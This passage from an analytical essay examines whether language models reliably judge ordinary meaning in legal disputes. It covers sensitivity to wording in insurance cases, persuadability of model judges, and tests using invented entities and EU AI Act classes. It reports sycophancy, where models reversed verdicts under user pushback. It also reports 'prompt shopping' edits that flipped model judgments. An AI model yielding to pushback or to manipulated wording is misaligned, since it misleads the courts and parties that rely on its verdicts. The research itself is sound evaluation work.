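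The fourth premise has some advantages. Courts rarely have the time or money for surveys, and judges who pick one dictionary definition over another seldom explain the choice. Publishing the question and answer, as Newsom recommends, is more transparent, but it doesn't reveal the questions someone tried and discarded. A lawyer could test 20 wordings and submit the one with the most helpful answer, which critics call prompt shopping. Newsom also anticipated prompt shopping and compared it to hunting for a favourable dictionary. It works only if verdicts change with the wording, so the argument also depends on invariance.

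### 138 insurance disputes in nine question forms

Purushothama and colleagues tested both points with 138 short disputes that other researchers had written from real insurance policies. Each dispute included a definition from a policy and a description of a loss. In one, a policy covers a car and its accessories, and an accident damages the satnav inside. More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had judged whether the policy covered the loss, with about 30 judgments per dispute.

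The researchers presented every dispute in nine forms to 15 models. The models ranged from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to GPT-4, and most were base or instruction-tuned models with little other post-training. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument depends on the scale of the training data, not on later refinements. They took the verdict from the probabilities of the first token, adding up the probabilities of variants such as "yes", "Yes" and "YES".

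Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of item and model produced the same verdict in all nine forms. For the rest, the minority verdict is the one that appeared in four forms or fewer. The table shows how often each form produced the minority verdict, based on the researchers' counts.

| Question | Gave the minority verdict |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
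| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

Nine of the 2,070 results were unanimous across all nine forms. Coin tosses would produce about eight, because nine tosses all land the same way once in 256 attempts on average. But the models were not all answering at random. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in seven or eight of the nine forms for 120 of the 138 items, while coin tosses would do so for about 24.

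Llama-1B, the smallest instruction-tuned model, showed a different pattern. Its verdicts split five to four on 129 of the 138 items. A model that always said "yes" and always chose A would also split five to four, with "covered" in five forms and "not covered" in four, whatever the dispute. Llama-1B was probably repeating an answer with little regard to the question, so its changes of verdict are weak evidence of sensitivity to phrasing.

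Some forms are also less relevant to ordinary use than others. Few judges would ask whether a model disagrees that someone is not covered, and Purushothama and colleagues note that people find this question hard too. But even without the four forms that most often gave the minority verdict, the models were unanimous on only 33% of items. The participants answered only a plain question, so we don't know how often people would contradict themselves across the nine forms.

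#### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Even when asked a plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes, and three more did so on at least 127. The researchers call such models "stopped clocks". The next table shows how many disputes each model called covered when asked this question. Most people called 84 of them covered.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
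|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 28 | 59 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 0 |
| Llama 3B | 127 | 53 |
| Llama 1B | 138 | 138 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 70 | 53 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 | 131 |

Instruction tuning changed the counts a lot, but in no consistent direction. (The two versions of Llama 70B come from slightly different releases, so tuning may not explain all of the change in its counts.) The tuned versions' probabilities still tended to be more informative about human answers. With the best question form for each model, the share of variation in human answers that the probabilities explained ($R^2$) rose from 0.25 to 0.52 for Llama 70B and from 0.04 to 0.20 for Llama 8B. It stayed near zero for Llama 1B and fell only for Gemma, from 0.10 to 0.06. Tuning therefore often improved a model's ranking of the disputes but also shifted the point at which it switched from "not covered" to "covered".

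#### The match with human judgment

GPT-4 matched people best. In the plain form its $R^2$ was 0.60, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. The researchers then used the human answers to find the best cutoff between "covered" and "not covered" for GPT-4's probabilities. With that cutoff, the probabilities predicted the majority verdict for 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

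Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that gets one dispute in six wrong is not good enough for a court. They also discuss Martínez's study of terms from real US cases, in which GPT-4 agreed with most lay people on 78% of items and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez drew a more favourable conclusion from nearly the same figure, because judges, lawyers and lay people also disagreed with one another.

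The dispute is partly about what to compare the model with. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which is more optimistic about using models in law, describes a study that asked people and models questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. A typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points away from the average answer, while GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away and Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9. So these models predicted the average answer about as well as one ordinary person's opinion would. That is respectable, but a judge can already offer one person's opinion, and Newsom's argument depends on the model doing better than that because it has read so much more. If many courts used the same model, its mistakes could also spread further than a single judge's, a risk Corbo discusses as "algorithmic monoculture".

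#### The leaking bathtub

GPT-4 seems to have badly misjudged one insurance dispute. Belinda's home insurance covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. Belinda, a sculptor, fills a bathtub with paint to dip sculptures in. The tub cracks, and paint leaks through the floor and damages the walls. Only 17% of people said the policy covered this. GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 0.85 higher than "not covered", which puts "covered" at about 0.925 if the two add up to nearly 1.

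The obvious reason to deny the claim is that paint is not water. But the researchers had added an instruction to the original dispute, asking GPT-4 to decide by "considering just how 'internal source' would be understood" by ordinary speakers. A bathtub is clearly an internal source, so a model that took the instruction literally could answer "yes" without considering the word "water". GPT-4 may also have given weight to the policy's purpose, since a homeowner who buys cover for leaks would probably want it to include this one. Asking the question again with "water" in place of "internal source" would help separate these explanations. Without that test, the example is weaker evidence that GPT-4 misunderstood a word than it appears from the numbers.

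### Paraphrases, arguments and pressure

According to Purushothama and colleagues, Jonathan Choi used Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes, and found considerable sensitivity across models, training methods and ways of reading the answer. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may have been a proper response to a different question. Waldon and colleagues edited Newsom's two questions until a model gave the opposite judgment. This shows that prompt shopping can work, but not how often an innocent change of wording would reverse a verdict.

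Courts need judges to respond to arguments, so some sensitivity to what the parties write is desirable. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether models respond too much to arguments. They took 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty set-ups, which differed in the model used and how much reasoning it did, then acted as judges. Each judge saw the facts and one argument for each side.

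Every set-up could be persuaded to some degree. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so an advocate's skill should have made no difference to a judge who decided on the merits. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to just over 90% of the time.

A model could be hard to persuade and still have poor judgment. GPT-5 nano, a small model, was the least affected by the advocate's skill when it used minimal reasoning. But when Suttle and Lillis gave it only an argument against its earlier verdict, it reversed that verdict 82% of the time. Apparently, either side's argument could sway it, and it could not tell which was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, reversed its verdict in 7% to 11% of these one-sided trials.

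The researchers also ran the one-sided test as a conversation, in which the model was given its own earlier verdict and then a user's argument for the other side. With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials when given only the argument and in 55% when given the conversation. The case and the argument were the same, so the extra changes came from the conversational setting, in which a user was pushing back. Changing a verdict for that reason is a much clearer fault than being persuaded by a good argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute the extra changes to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that post-training for helpfulness can produce.

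Their test of argument order comes closest to a pure rewording, because reversing the order adds and removes nothing. The reversal changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. However, a model may also change its verdict when it gets the same prompt twice. Suttle and Lillis measured this with prompts that contained no arguments, and reported how often each model gave its more common verdict on a case. If that share averages $s$ across cases, two runs will disagree between $1-s$ and $2s(1-s)$ of the time. The table compares this range with the effect of reversing the order.

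| Judge | Verdict changed when the order changed | Expected from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 11% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 18% | 3–6% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% |

The order of arguments clearly affected the verdicts of Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 nano. Gemini's changes could all be random. The comparison is only approximate, because adding arguments might make a model more or less consistent. Repeating each full prompt in the same order would have been a better control.

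### Separating wording from chance

The missing control is the central idea of Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*. They studied models that grade text written by other models, a common use that resembles applying a rule. They gave 25 models 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged. The cost of rewording is then

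$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}} - A_{\text{repeated}},$$

where each $A$ is the share of items on which a model gave the same answer both times. If a model agrees with itself on 95% of repeated questions and 90% of reworded ones, rewording costs 5 percentage points.

Rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 points when models judged whether a statement was true and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The average drop was 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant passage and 4.5 points when they chose the better response. A five-point scale leaves more room for inconsistent answers than a yes-or-no question, but agreement on coherence still fell the most when the researchers reduced the scale to two values.

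"Coherent" is much vaguer than "factually correct", and the same models faced both tasks under the same method, which makes the comparison useful. But the vagueness also makes it harder to be sure that the reworded instructions meant the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the phrasing may shift the implied threshold for a rating, and no independent judge checked that the pairs were equivalent.

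The temperature setting can also affect how sensitive a model appears to a change of wording, as it can with the extra grain of sand in a sorites test. If a model's probability of "yes" is 0.52 under one wording and 0.48 under another, the difference hardly shows in answers sampled at a temperature of 1, but greedy decoding always produces "yes" for the first wording and "no" for the second.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, observed this effect in practice. When they lowered the temperature of a Qwen model from 1 to 0, their measure of random variation between calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but their measure of variation between prompts rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Setting the temperature to zero to get reliable verdicts may therefore make them depend more on the wording. Purushothama and colleagues counted the more probable answer as the verdict,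 as greedy decoding does, so some of the reversals they found could have come from small changes in probability.

### Weak models or open questions

These results seem to conflict with evidence that models apply rules and legal concepts consistently. In the experiments by Nunes and colleagues, a rule's text and purpose affected models' verdicts under every system prompt. *Generative Gap Filling* reports that results converged across model families, settings and prompt variations, and that people disagreed with one another much more than models did. *The Generative Reasonable Person* found that effects ran in the same direction across models with different architectures, although they were often stronger or weaker than in people. In the negligence experiment, for example, models responded to social norms more strongly than people did.

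Part of the conflict disappears once we notice that a feature can have a steady effect while individual verdicts change. Suppose that the probability $p$ of the verdict "broke the rule" depends on the case and the wording in this way:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s_c + b_w.$$

Here $s_c$ is how strongly the case favours that verdict, and $b_w$ is the shift caused by the wording. Suppose that, under the apartment rule against shoes, $s_c$ is 4 for dirty boots and 0.4 for brand-new shoes. With a neutral wording ($b_w=0$), the probabilities of that verdict are 98% and 60%. With a wording that pushes towards "no" ($b_w=-1$), they are 95% and 35%. The dirt on the boots adds 3.6 on this scale under both wordings, so researchers studying the rule's purpose would call the model robust, while researchers studying verdicts would report that it reversed its decision about new shoes.

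On this account, rewording should reverse verdicts mostly in borderline cases, so a model that always gives the same verdict on clear cases could still be unreliable in the cases that reach a court. Purushothama and colleagues released their results, so one could check whether verdicts changed mostly in disputes that divided people. However, the account can't explain why, for one form of the question with a double negative, the larger Llama's probabilities were negatively correlated with human judgments. A constant shift in the probabilities would not produce a negative correlation, so the model was probably misreading the question.

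The studies also used different models. Most of those in the insurance study were small or lightly trained, and even GPT-4 dates from 2023. Weakness alone can make a model's answers change with the wording. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on questions from the US law school admission test, where each question has one correct answer. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on 1,037 questions under three prompts: one with no special instructions, one that asked it to act as an expert, and one that allowed only a single letter as a reply.

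The scores of a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, hardly changed with the prompt either, staying between 56.6% and 57.9%. When Ku shuffled the answer choices, the model's average score barely moved, but its result changed on 30% of the questions, with 150 going from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right. GPT-5's result changed on 0.5%. Much of the small model's instability was random, since it gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 35% of questions.

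The LSAT result can't show that strong models are stable on open questions. A model that scores above 98% under two prompts must give the same answer to almost every question under both, because two correct answers to the same question must agree. Borderline cases don't constrain a model's answers in this way. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict on 17% of the split appeals when the order of the arguments changed, though chance may explain most of those changes.

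The coherence ratings are better evidence that open questions cause instability even in strong models. For Claude Opus 4.7, rewording lowered agreement by 3 points on factual statements and by 18 on coherence. Some newer models did better on coherence. Agreement fell by 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 33 for the much older Llama 3 8B. So both explanations seem partly right. Weak models are unstable even on questions with a clear answer, while stronger models are unstable mainly on open questions.

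Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including reasoning models, on constitutional reasoning and found that logically irrelevant features heavily influenced their answers. The models got fewer than 70% of 196,000 evaluations right, and some medium-sized models without reasoning outperformed open-weight reasoning models. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that larger reasoning models gave way to misleading legal context more readily than some smaller instruction-tuned models. The paper suggests that training a model to build long chains of reasoning may make it more likely to rationalise whatever the prompt contains. This is a hypothesis, and the models also differed in other ways.

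Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) conducted the most direct rerun of the insurance study, using GPT-5 and new human judgments. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, but its answers still did not correlate well with human judgments. Schneider and Anastasopoulos similarly report that the most advanced models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but still sometimes give implausible answers. The rerun used fewer question forms than the original study. GPT-5 is also no longer among the strongest models, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed.

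If this result holds, newer models make prompt shopping harder, but that doesn't show that their verdicts match what ordinary people mean. A verdict can stay the same across wordings, or across many models, and still consistently differ from the human one. When Patel and colleagues asked how long the government may reasonably detain an immigrant before removal, a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human answer about 94% of the time. A judge who put that question to several models to guard against the quirks of any one would probably have received similar answers that differed from the public's.

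## Invented things and beings described to a model

A model may give consistent verdicts on bicycles in parks because its training data contained many arguments about them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking about something they invented. If a question describes a "dorvel", a made-up machine that appears in no rule or court case, the model has no earlier verdict to repeat and has to work from the description.

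In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested how nine models revise a conclusion as new facts arrive. They used meaningless names such as "Kitylu" because a model that denies that penguins can fly may be recalling a fact about penguins instead of applying an exception stated in the question. The researchers argue that with such names a correct answer can only come from the stated premises, though a model can also guess. When the facts concerned general rules with exceptions, nearly all the models handled a new fact better if it supported their earlier conclusion than if it overturned it. An experimenter who reveals an invented entity's features one at a time may therefore get a verdict that depends too much on the first few.

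### The weight of a feature

Suppose we vary the dorvel in four ways. It carries a passenger or waters flower beds. It has four wheels and a cabin, or it is shaped like a barrel on legs. Its maker is a car company or a garden-tool company, and its name is "dorvelmobile" or "dorvel". The combinations give $2^4 = 16$ descriptions. We ask the model whether the park rule forbids each one and record the probability of "yes". We calculate a feature's weight the same way as the effects of a rule's text and purpose, by subtracting the mean probability without the feature from the mean with it.

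Each mean covers eight descriptions that include every combination of the other three features, so those features cannot account for the difference. The results might look like this.

| Feature | Mean with it | Mean without it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a passenger | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Four wheels and a cabin | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Named "dorvelmobile" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Made by a car company | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

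This imaginary model's verdicts depend mostly on what the machine does, but also on its name. The name's influence is more worrying, because renaming a machine doesn't change the machine itself, although a reader might reasonably take "-mobile" as a clue that it transports people.

A weight is an average, so it may not show how features combine. The 0.20 for wheels and a cabin could mean that they add 0.20 to every verdict, or that they add 0.40 when the dorvel carries a passenger and nothing when it waters flowers. We would have to measure the effect separately for each use to find out.

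Researchers already use this method with people. For *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, 1,163 people judged how wrong it would be to harm the artificial beings described in 30,238 profiles, 26 per person. The profiles varied at random on 11 features, which allows at least 2,048 combinations. All 11 features affected the answers, and the ability to express emotion was among the most important.

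Even when a machine is invented, a model may judge it by its resemblance to a familiar one. A dorvel with a passenger, four wheels and a cabin is very like a golf cart, so the model's verdict may come from what it has learned about golf carts and not from the separate features. This isn't necessarily a fault, since Hart himself tested new cases by their resemblance to plain ones.

The wording of a description can also give hints. "The dorvel drives along the path" suggests a vehicle more strongly than "the dorvel moves along the path", and mentioning an engine at all suggests that engines matter. Readers may also infer unstated features, such as assuming that a car company's machine has an engine. Experimenters can reduce these problems by mentioning the same features in every description, including the absent ones ("it has no engine"), and by writing each description in several ways.

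### New names for new objects

If the council added dorvels to its rule by name, the attendant would have to decide how different a machine can be and still count as a dorvel. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of judgment with pictures. Its Novel Visual References Dataset starts from 90 concepts. Thirty are familiar things, 30 are mixtures, such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and 30 are objects unlike anything real. All have made-up names; a chair, for example, is a "blomwich". The researchers altered each picture in 11 ways, in up to 20 cumulative steps, so each sequence is in effect a sorites series that begins with a clear case.

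Five models and 30 people saw an original picture beside an altered one and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the new name. The models were GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models. The people made 2,400 judgments, three for each of 800 pairs.

Changes of shape, especially missing or extra parts, affected both human and model ratings the most, while changes of colour had much less effect. Rank correlations between the human and model ratings ran from about 0.69 for the weakest model to 0.93 for the strongest. However, the models kept using the name for objects that people rejected. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, the average human rating was below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

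Some of this leniency may come from a tendency to agree. The researchers gave one of the small models, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely unrelated objects, for which they expected any person to answer 1 or 2. Its most common answer was 3, and it answered 6 in 30% of cases. They did not run this check on the other models. Asking whether the two objects need different names, as well as whether they could share one, would help show whether a model is applying the name broadly or just agreeing.

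People were also stricter about invented objects than about familiar ones. By the last step, they rated invented objects about two points lower on average, while the models rated both kinds nearly the same. Tür and colleagues connect this to a theory that people believe familiar categories have hidden properties that stay the same when appearances change. A simpler explanation is that people have seen chairs with different numbers of legs but only one example of each invented object, so they don't know which of its parts are optional. If so, their caution was sensible, and a model without it might extend a ban on one new machine to others that only loosely resemble it.

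The researchers checked 100 of the more complex picture alterations by hand and found 18 of them noisy or otherwise undesirable. But people and models saw the same pictures, so poor images would not easily explain why the models were more lenient.

In another task, the models saw an object's new name once and then had to complete a caption for an altered picture of it. They used the new names most for invented objects and least for familiar ones, and GPT-4o Mini favored ordinary names such as "chair" especially strongly. Laws and contracts often give a familiar word an unusual definition, so a model applying them might revert to the word's usual meaning, although the study did not test definitions in rules.

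### Familiar words in new combinations

New things often get their names from old words. A racing car is clearly a car, but it is less clear whether a toy car is one, and the answer could decide whether the park rule covers it. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) compared models with people on 798 adjective-noun pairs, using questions such as "Is a homemade cat a cat?" with five answers from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Of these pairs, 180 never occurred in C4, a large collection of web text that the researchers used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data.

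The models did about as well on the unseen pairs as on common ones, which suggests that they were not recalling answers. The larger models also did better than a program that predicted each answer by averaging people's answers to similar common pairs, so simple analogy with known pairs probably doesn't explain their answers either. But the scoring was so lenient that giving one fixed answer for each of two types of adjective did almost as well as the best model.

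A few sentences of context often determine whether a fake thing still counts as the thing. A fake crowd is still a crowd if it is made up of paid actors, but not if it is made up of mannequins. Given 56 short stories of this kind, the three best models, including Llama 3 70B, chose the intended answer about as often as people did.

Without a story, people disagree, and the test becomes whether a model's probabilities match the human response distribution. Ross and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of people and of the model's probability on answer $i$, and $M_i$ is the average of the two, then

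$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The researchers counted a score of up to 0.25 as reasonably human-like, and Llama 3 70B met that limit on 75.3% of the pairs. The limit is rather loose. If 60% of people give one answer and 40% another, a model that puts all its probability on the majority's answer still passes, with a score of 0.24.

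Llama got the worst possible score, 1.00, on whether a homemade cat is a cat. People's answers were spread evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes", while Llama put its probability on "definitely yes". "Homemade" usually doesn't change what a noun means, since homemade soup is soup. Llama apparently applied this pattern to the cat, while people probably noticed that nobody can make a real cat at home.

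The researchers had Llama write 12 short stories about a homemade cat and judge the cat in each one. Many of the stories involved knitted or cardboard cats, and the score improved to 0.33. Across all the pairs, though, the story method lowered the share of human-like results to 61.4%. Asking a model to imagine the thing first may therefore help with odd combinations without being a good general method. Most of the models answered "definitely yes" to the question in the paper's title, while people tended to prefer "probably yes".

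### Features implied by "because" and "although"

A description can imply a thing's features without stating them. If someone says "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", we can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" leads to the same conclusion, because the speaker prefers wugs despite that drawback. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on such inferences. They put each of 740 sentences into 12 prompts, for a total of 8,880 items. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

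Thirteen of the 17 models scored at least five percentage points above chance on sentences with "because" and similar words. Every model performed at chance level on sentences with "although", "even though" and similar words. A version of Qwen-2.5 that its developers had trained to reason before answering also did poorly on the "although" group, though it did best on the other kinds of sentence.

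Brubaker and colleagues then replaced the made-up names with real things, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Scores rose significantly, and larger models did better than smaller ones, which they had not done with made-up names. The models could answer these questions from what they knew about mangos, without relying on the word "because". This is good evidence that invented entities are useful in tests, since a test with only familiar things would have made the models look better at following a description than they were.

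The failure with "although" is harder to interpret because the researchers treated one answer as correct but acknowledge that some contexts would support a different reading. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger current models may do better.

The made-up names were not entirely new to the models. "Wug" comes from a 1958 study of children's language, and models build any made-up word from pieces already in their vocabulary. Brubaker and colleagues therefore swapped the names, so that a preference for one name would not raise a model's score.

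### Aliens and other hypothetical beings

Some rules depend on whether something is alive, is a person or can suffer. A law against cruelty to animals, for example, would be hard to apply to a newly discovered creature. No published experiment seems to vary the features of an invented being independently, ask models whether it has these properties, and compare how much each feature affects the models' answers and people's. Researchers have, however, run this kind of experiment with people alone.

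In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues described imaginary aliens to 652 people in three experiments. In the second experiment, 212 people compared pairs of species that differed in one feature. They rated how conscious each species was and chose which of two groups, one of each species, to save from a fire. The group with the feature always had ten members. If a participant saved it, the next participant saw a larger group without the feature, and otherwise a smaller one. Over many participants, the size of the group without the feature settled around the number that people valued as much as the ten.

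| Feature | Aliens without it that people valued as much as ten with it |
|---|---|
| Can tell very similar objects apart | 16.2 |
| Can link a light to a treat that comes later | 14.6 |
| Recognises itself in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Has the same DNA building blocks as humans | 12.2 |
| Has its eyes side by side | 11.1 |
| Has red blood | 10.9 |
| Has two limbs instead of five | 10.1 |
| Hides after stealing | 9.7 |

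A third experiment, with 390 people, found that every feature except hiding and the number of limbs significantly affected whom people chose to save. An alien's ability to recognise itself in a mirror raised ratings of its consciousness more than any other feature, but the ability to tell similar objects apart had a larger effect on whom people saved. A model could therefore match people on one question and not the other, so a fair test would ask both. Human answers may also be a poor standard, since participants rated aliens with red blood as more conscious than aliens with yellow blood, and it is hard to see why blood colour should matter.

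The description of an invented being must not reveal the answer being tested. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read about an invented AI called Corion. Telling them that Corion was sentient raised their average rating of its sentience from about 6 to 69, which mainly shows that they accepted the description. The effect on how they thought people should treat Corion was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.054).

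Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) ran an early test of models in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, using stories about unusual living things, such as a peanut in love. The models adapted to treat the peanut as alive and sentient, though not as well as people did. Following such a story is a different task from deciding whether a law about living things covers the peanut.

The closest experiment with newer models varied mental ability but used familiar species. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven models published moral dilemmas about humans and animals. The models showed no preference for either species when a human and an animal had equal mental abilities, and they tended to favour the animal when it was more capable. Most people favour a human over a chimpanzee in both situations. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models give weight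 to mental ability and not to species as such. But they assume that the models' training data included the dilemmas, along with arguments about which answers are ethical. Replacing the chimpanzee with an alien would make it harder for the models to reuse those arguments.

A model may also be reluctant to attribute minds to anything that isn't human. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how far robots, chatbots, animals and natural things such as the ocean have minds. The models' average ratings were lower than people's for all four groups. When the researchers blocked the internal signal that makes the models refuse unsafe requests, the ratings rose by 1.6 to 2.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale. A low rating for an invented robot may therefore be a result of safety training rather than the robot's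 described features. Replacing the robot with an alien that has the same abilities would not fully solve this problem, because the reluctance extended to animals.

Only one of these tests presents recent models with wholly unfamiliar beings, and it doesn't measure how they apply stated rules. *MORU*, part of the public test collection Inspect Evals, has 67 questions in each of three languages. Many concern organisms in the ocean of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, or digital agents that might have experiences. In one, a geologist wants to drill faster, which would probably kill any organisms nearby. Two small models grade each response for various qualities. Five models scored between 0.36 and 0.59 for taking precautions in case an unfamiliar being can suffer, but at least 0.93 for suggesting less harmful options. According to *MORU a benchmark for generalized moral compassion*, an announcement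 by one of the test's creators, every model in a larger group was weak on precaution.

The low scores count as failures only if the precaution was appropriate. Someone confident that simple software agents feel nothing could reasonably delete thousands of them without precautions. The questions also do not vary the beings' features independently, so the scores cannot show whether a more complex organism or a more lifelike agent would have changed the response. Giving models the pairs of aliens from Mazor and colleagues' experiments would show this, and the human answers would provide a comparison without anyone having to decide in advance how much precaution is right.

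## Old legal and ethical categories applied to new technologies

An experimenter who invents an alien or a machine can be fairly sure that nobody has classified it before. Real technologies are harder to use in tests because people start arguing about a new device as soon as they hear of it, and models learn from those arguments. The quality of a test therefore depends on what is new about the case.

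- A new description is a fresh account of a familiar kind of case, such as a story written yesterday about someone cycling through a park.
- A new item is another example of a known kind, such as this year's model of an electric bicycle.
- A new kind is something that no earlier decision about the category covers. The delivery robot is one for the council that banned vehicles. Surrogacy once raised the same problem for the word "mother", which matters in ethics as well as law.

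### What a training cutoff guarantees

Material written after a model's training cutoff is guaranteed to contain new descriptions, but not new things. The stories that Nunes and colleagues wrote after the cutoff were still about dogs in restaurants and vehicles in parks. Recent material may also include new items, but a product launched last month usually resembles older ones. It is a new kind of thing only if the question of how to classify it also arose after the cutoff, and people may start debating that question years before the product goes on sale.

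A model's training data may not stop at the cutoff date its developer gives, as Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) point out in *KoAGE*, a test of newly coined Korean words. The test words are also hard to date. A check of 100 of them found earlier uses for 16, and the researchers then searched further back for first uses. A company may also update a model without changing its name, and a model with a search tool can look up text written after the cutoff.

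### Crypto-assets as securities

Lawsuits from after a model's training cutoff can raise questions that were already much debated before it, as an early study of cryptocurrency cases illustrates. A security is an investment such as a share or a bond, and sellers in the United States generally have to register securities first. *Large Language Models in Cryptocurrency Securities Cases* (Trozze, Kleinberg and Davies, 2023) tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 20 lawsuits from after June 2021, when its training data ended. The model read the facts alleged in each complaint and named the federal laws that the defendants might have broken. The researchers ran each case five times and used the charges in the real complaint as the reference answers.

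On average, about two-thirds of the laws GPT-3.5 named were right (a precision of 0.66), but it found only about a quarter of the charges (a recall of 0.25). In five of the cases, it found none of the charges in any run.

The model is long outdated, and even at the time these scores were weak evidence of whether it could recognise a security. It got no credit for a charge if it wrote that the defendants had sold "unregistered securities" but did not name the statute, even though it had classified the asset as the complaint did. The reference answers were also accusations rather than rulings, and lawyers sometimes leave out a charge for strategic reasons.

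The lawsuits were new to the model but raised a familiar question. Investors had brought roughly 40 class actions over cryptocurrencies by June 2021, the first in 2016, so most of the cases were new examples of a familiar kind of dispute, or just new descriptions of one.

Well-known tokens would be no better as test items. *Crypto-asset Taxonomy for Investors and Regulators* (2026) lists INX as a security or financial instrument and puts bitcoin among other crypto-assets and commodities. A model trained on such lists could classify these tokens from memory. An invented token would avoid this problem, and researchers could vary its features one at a time, as with the dorvel.

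### The risk classes of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has given researchers many more cases. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict conditions for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring. The main requirement for limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, is to disclose that they are AI. The Act places almost no requirements on minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters.

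In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit one of these classes, and the intended class served as the reference answer. A small model, Mistral Small 3.2, then classified the systems using articles of the Act that a search program selected.

| Class | Systems | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
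| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Limited-risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Minimal-risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

The model matched the reference answer about 71% of the time. Its main error was classifying minimal-risk systems as limited-risk. Judging by the figures, it did this with roughly half or more of the 99 minimal-risk systems. Davvetas and colleagues attribute the error to the Act's lack of clear definitions for those two classes. The model was also asked to address privacy concerns and potential misuse, which could make almost any system look riskier and may have contributed to the error.

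Two earlier studies reported higher scores, but neither separated limited from minimal risk. Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024), in *ExploreGen*, had GPT-4 propose uses of facial recognition and classify them, and compliance experts judged 94.5% of its classifications correct. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a model's classifications of 138 uses of mobile and wearable devices matched those of two of the researchers 85% of the time. If we merge the two lowest classes in the newer study too, the small model's accuracy rises from 71% to at least 85%, so the earlier models may have scored higher mainly because their task was easier. The experts in *ExploreGen* were also reviewing answers GPT-4 had already given, and accepting a plausible answer is easier than reaching the same one independently.

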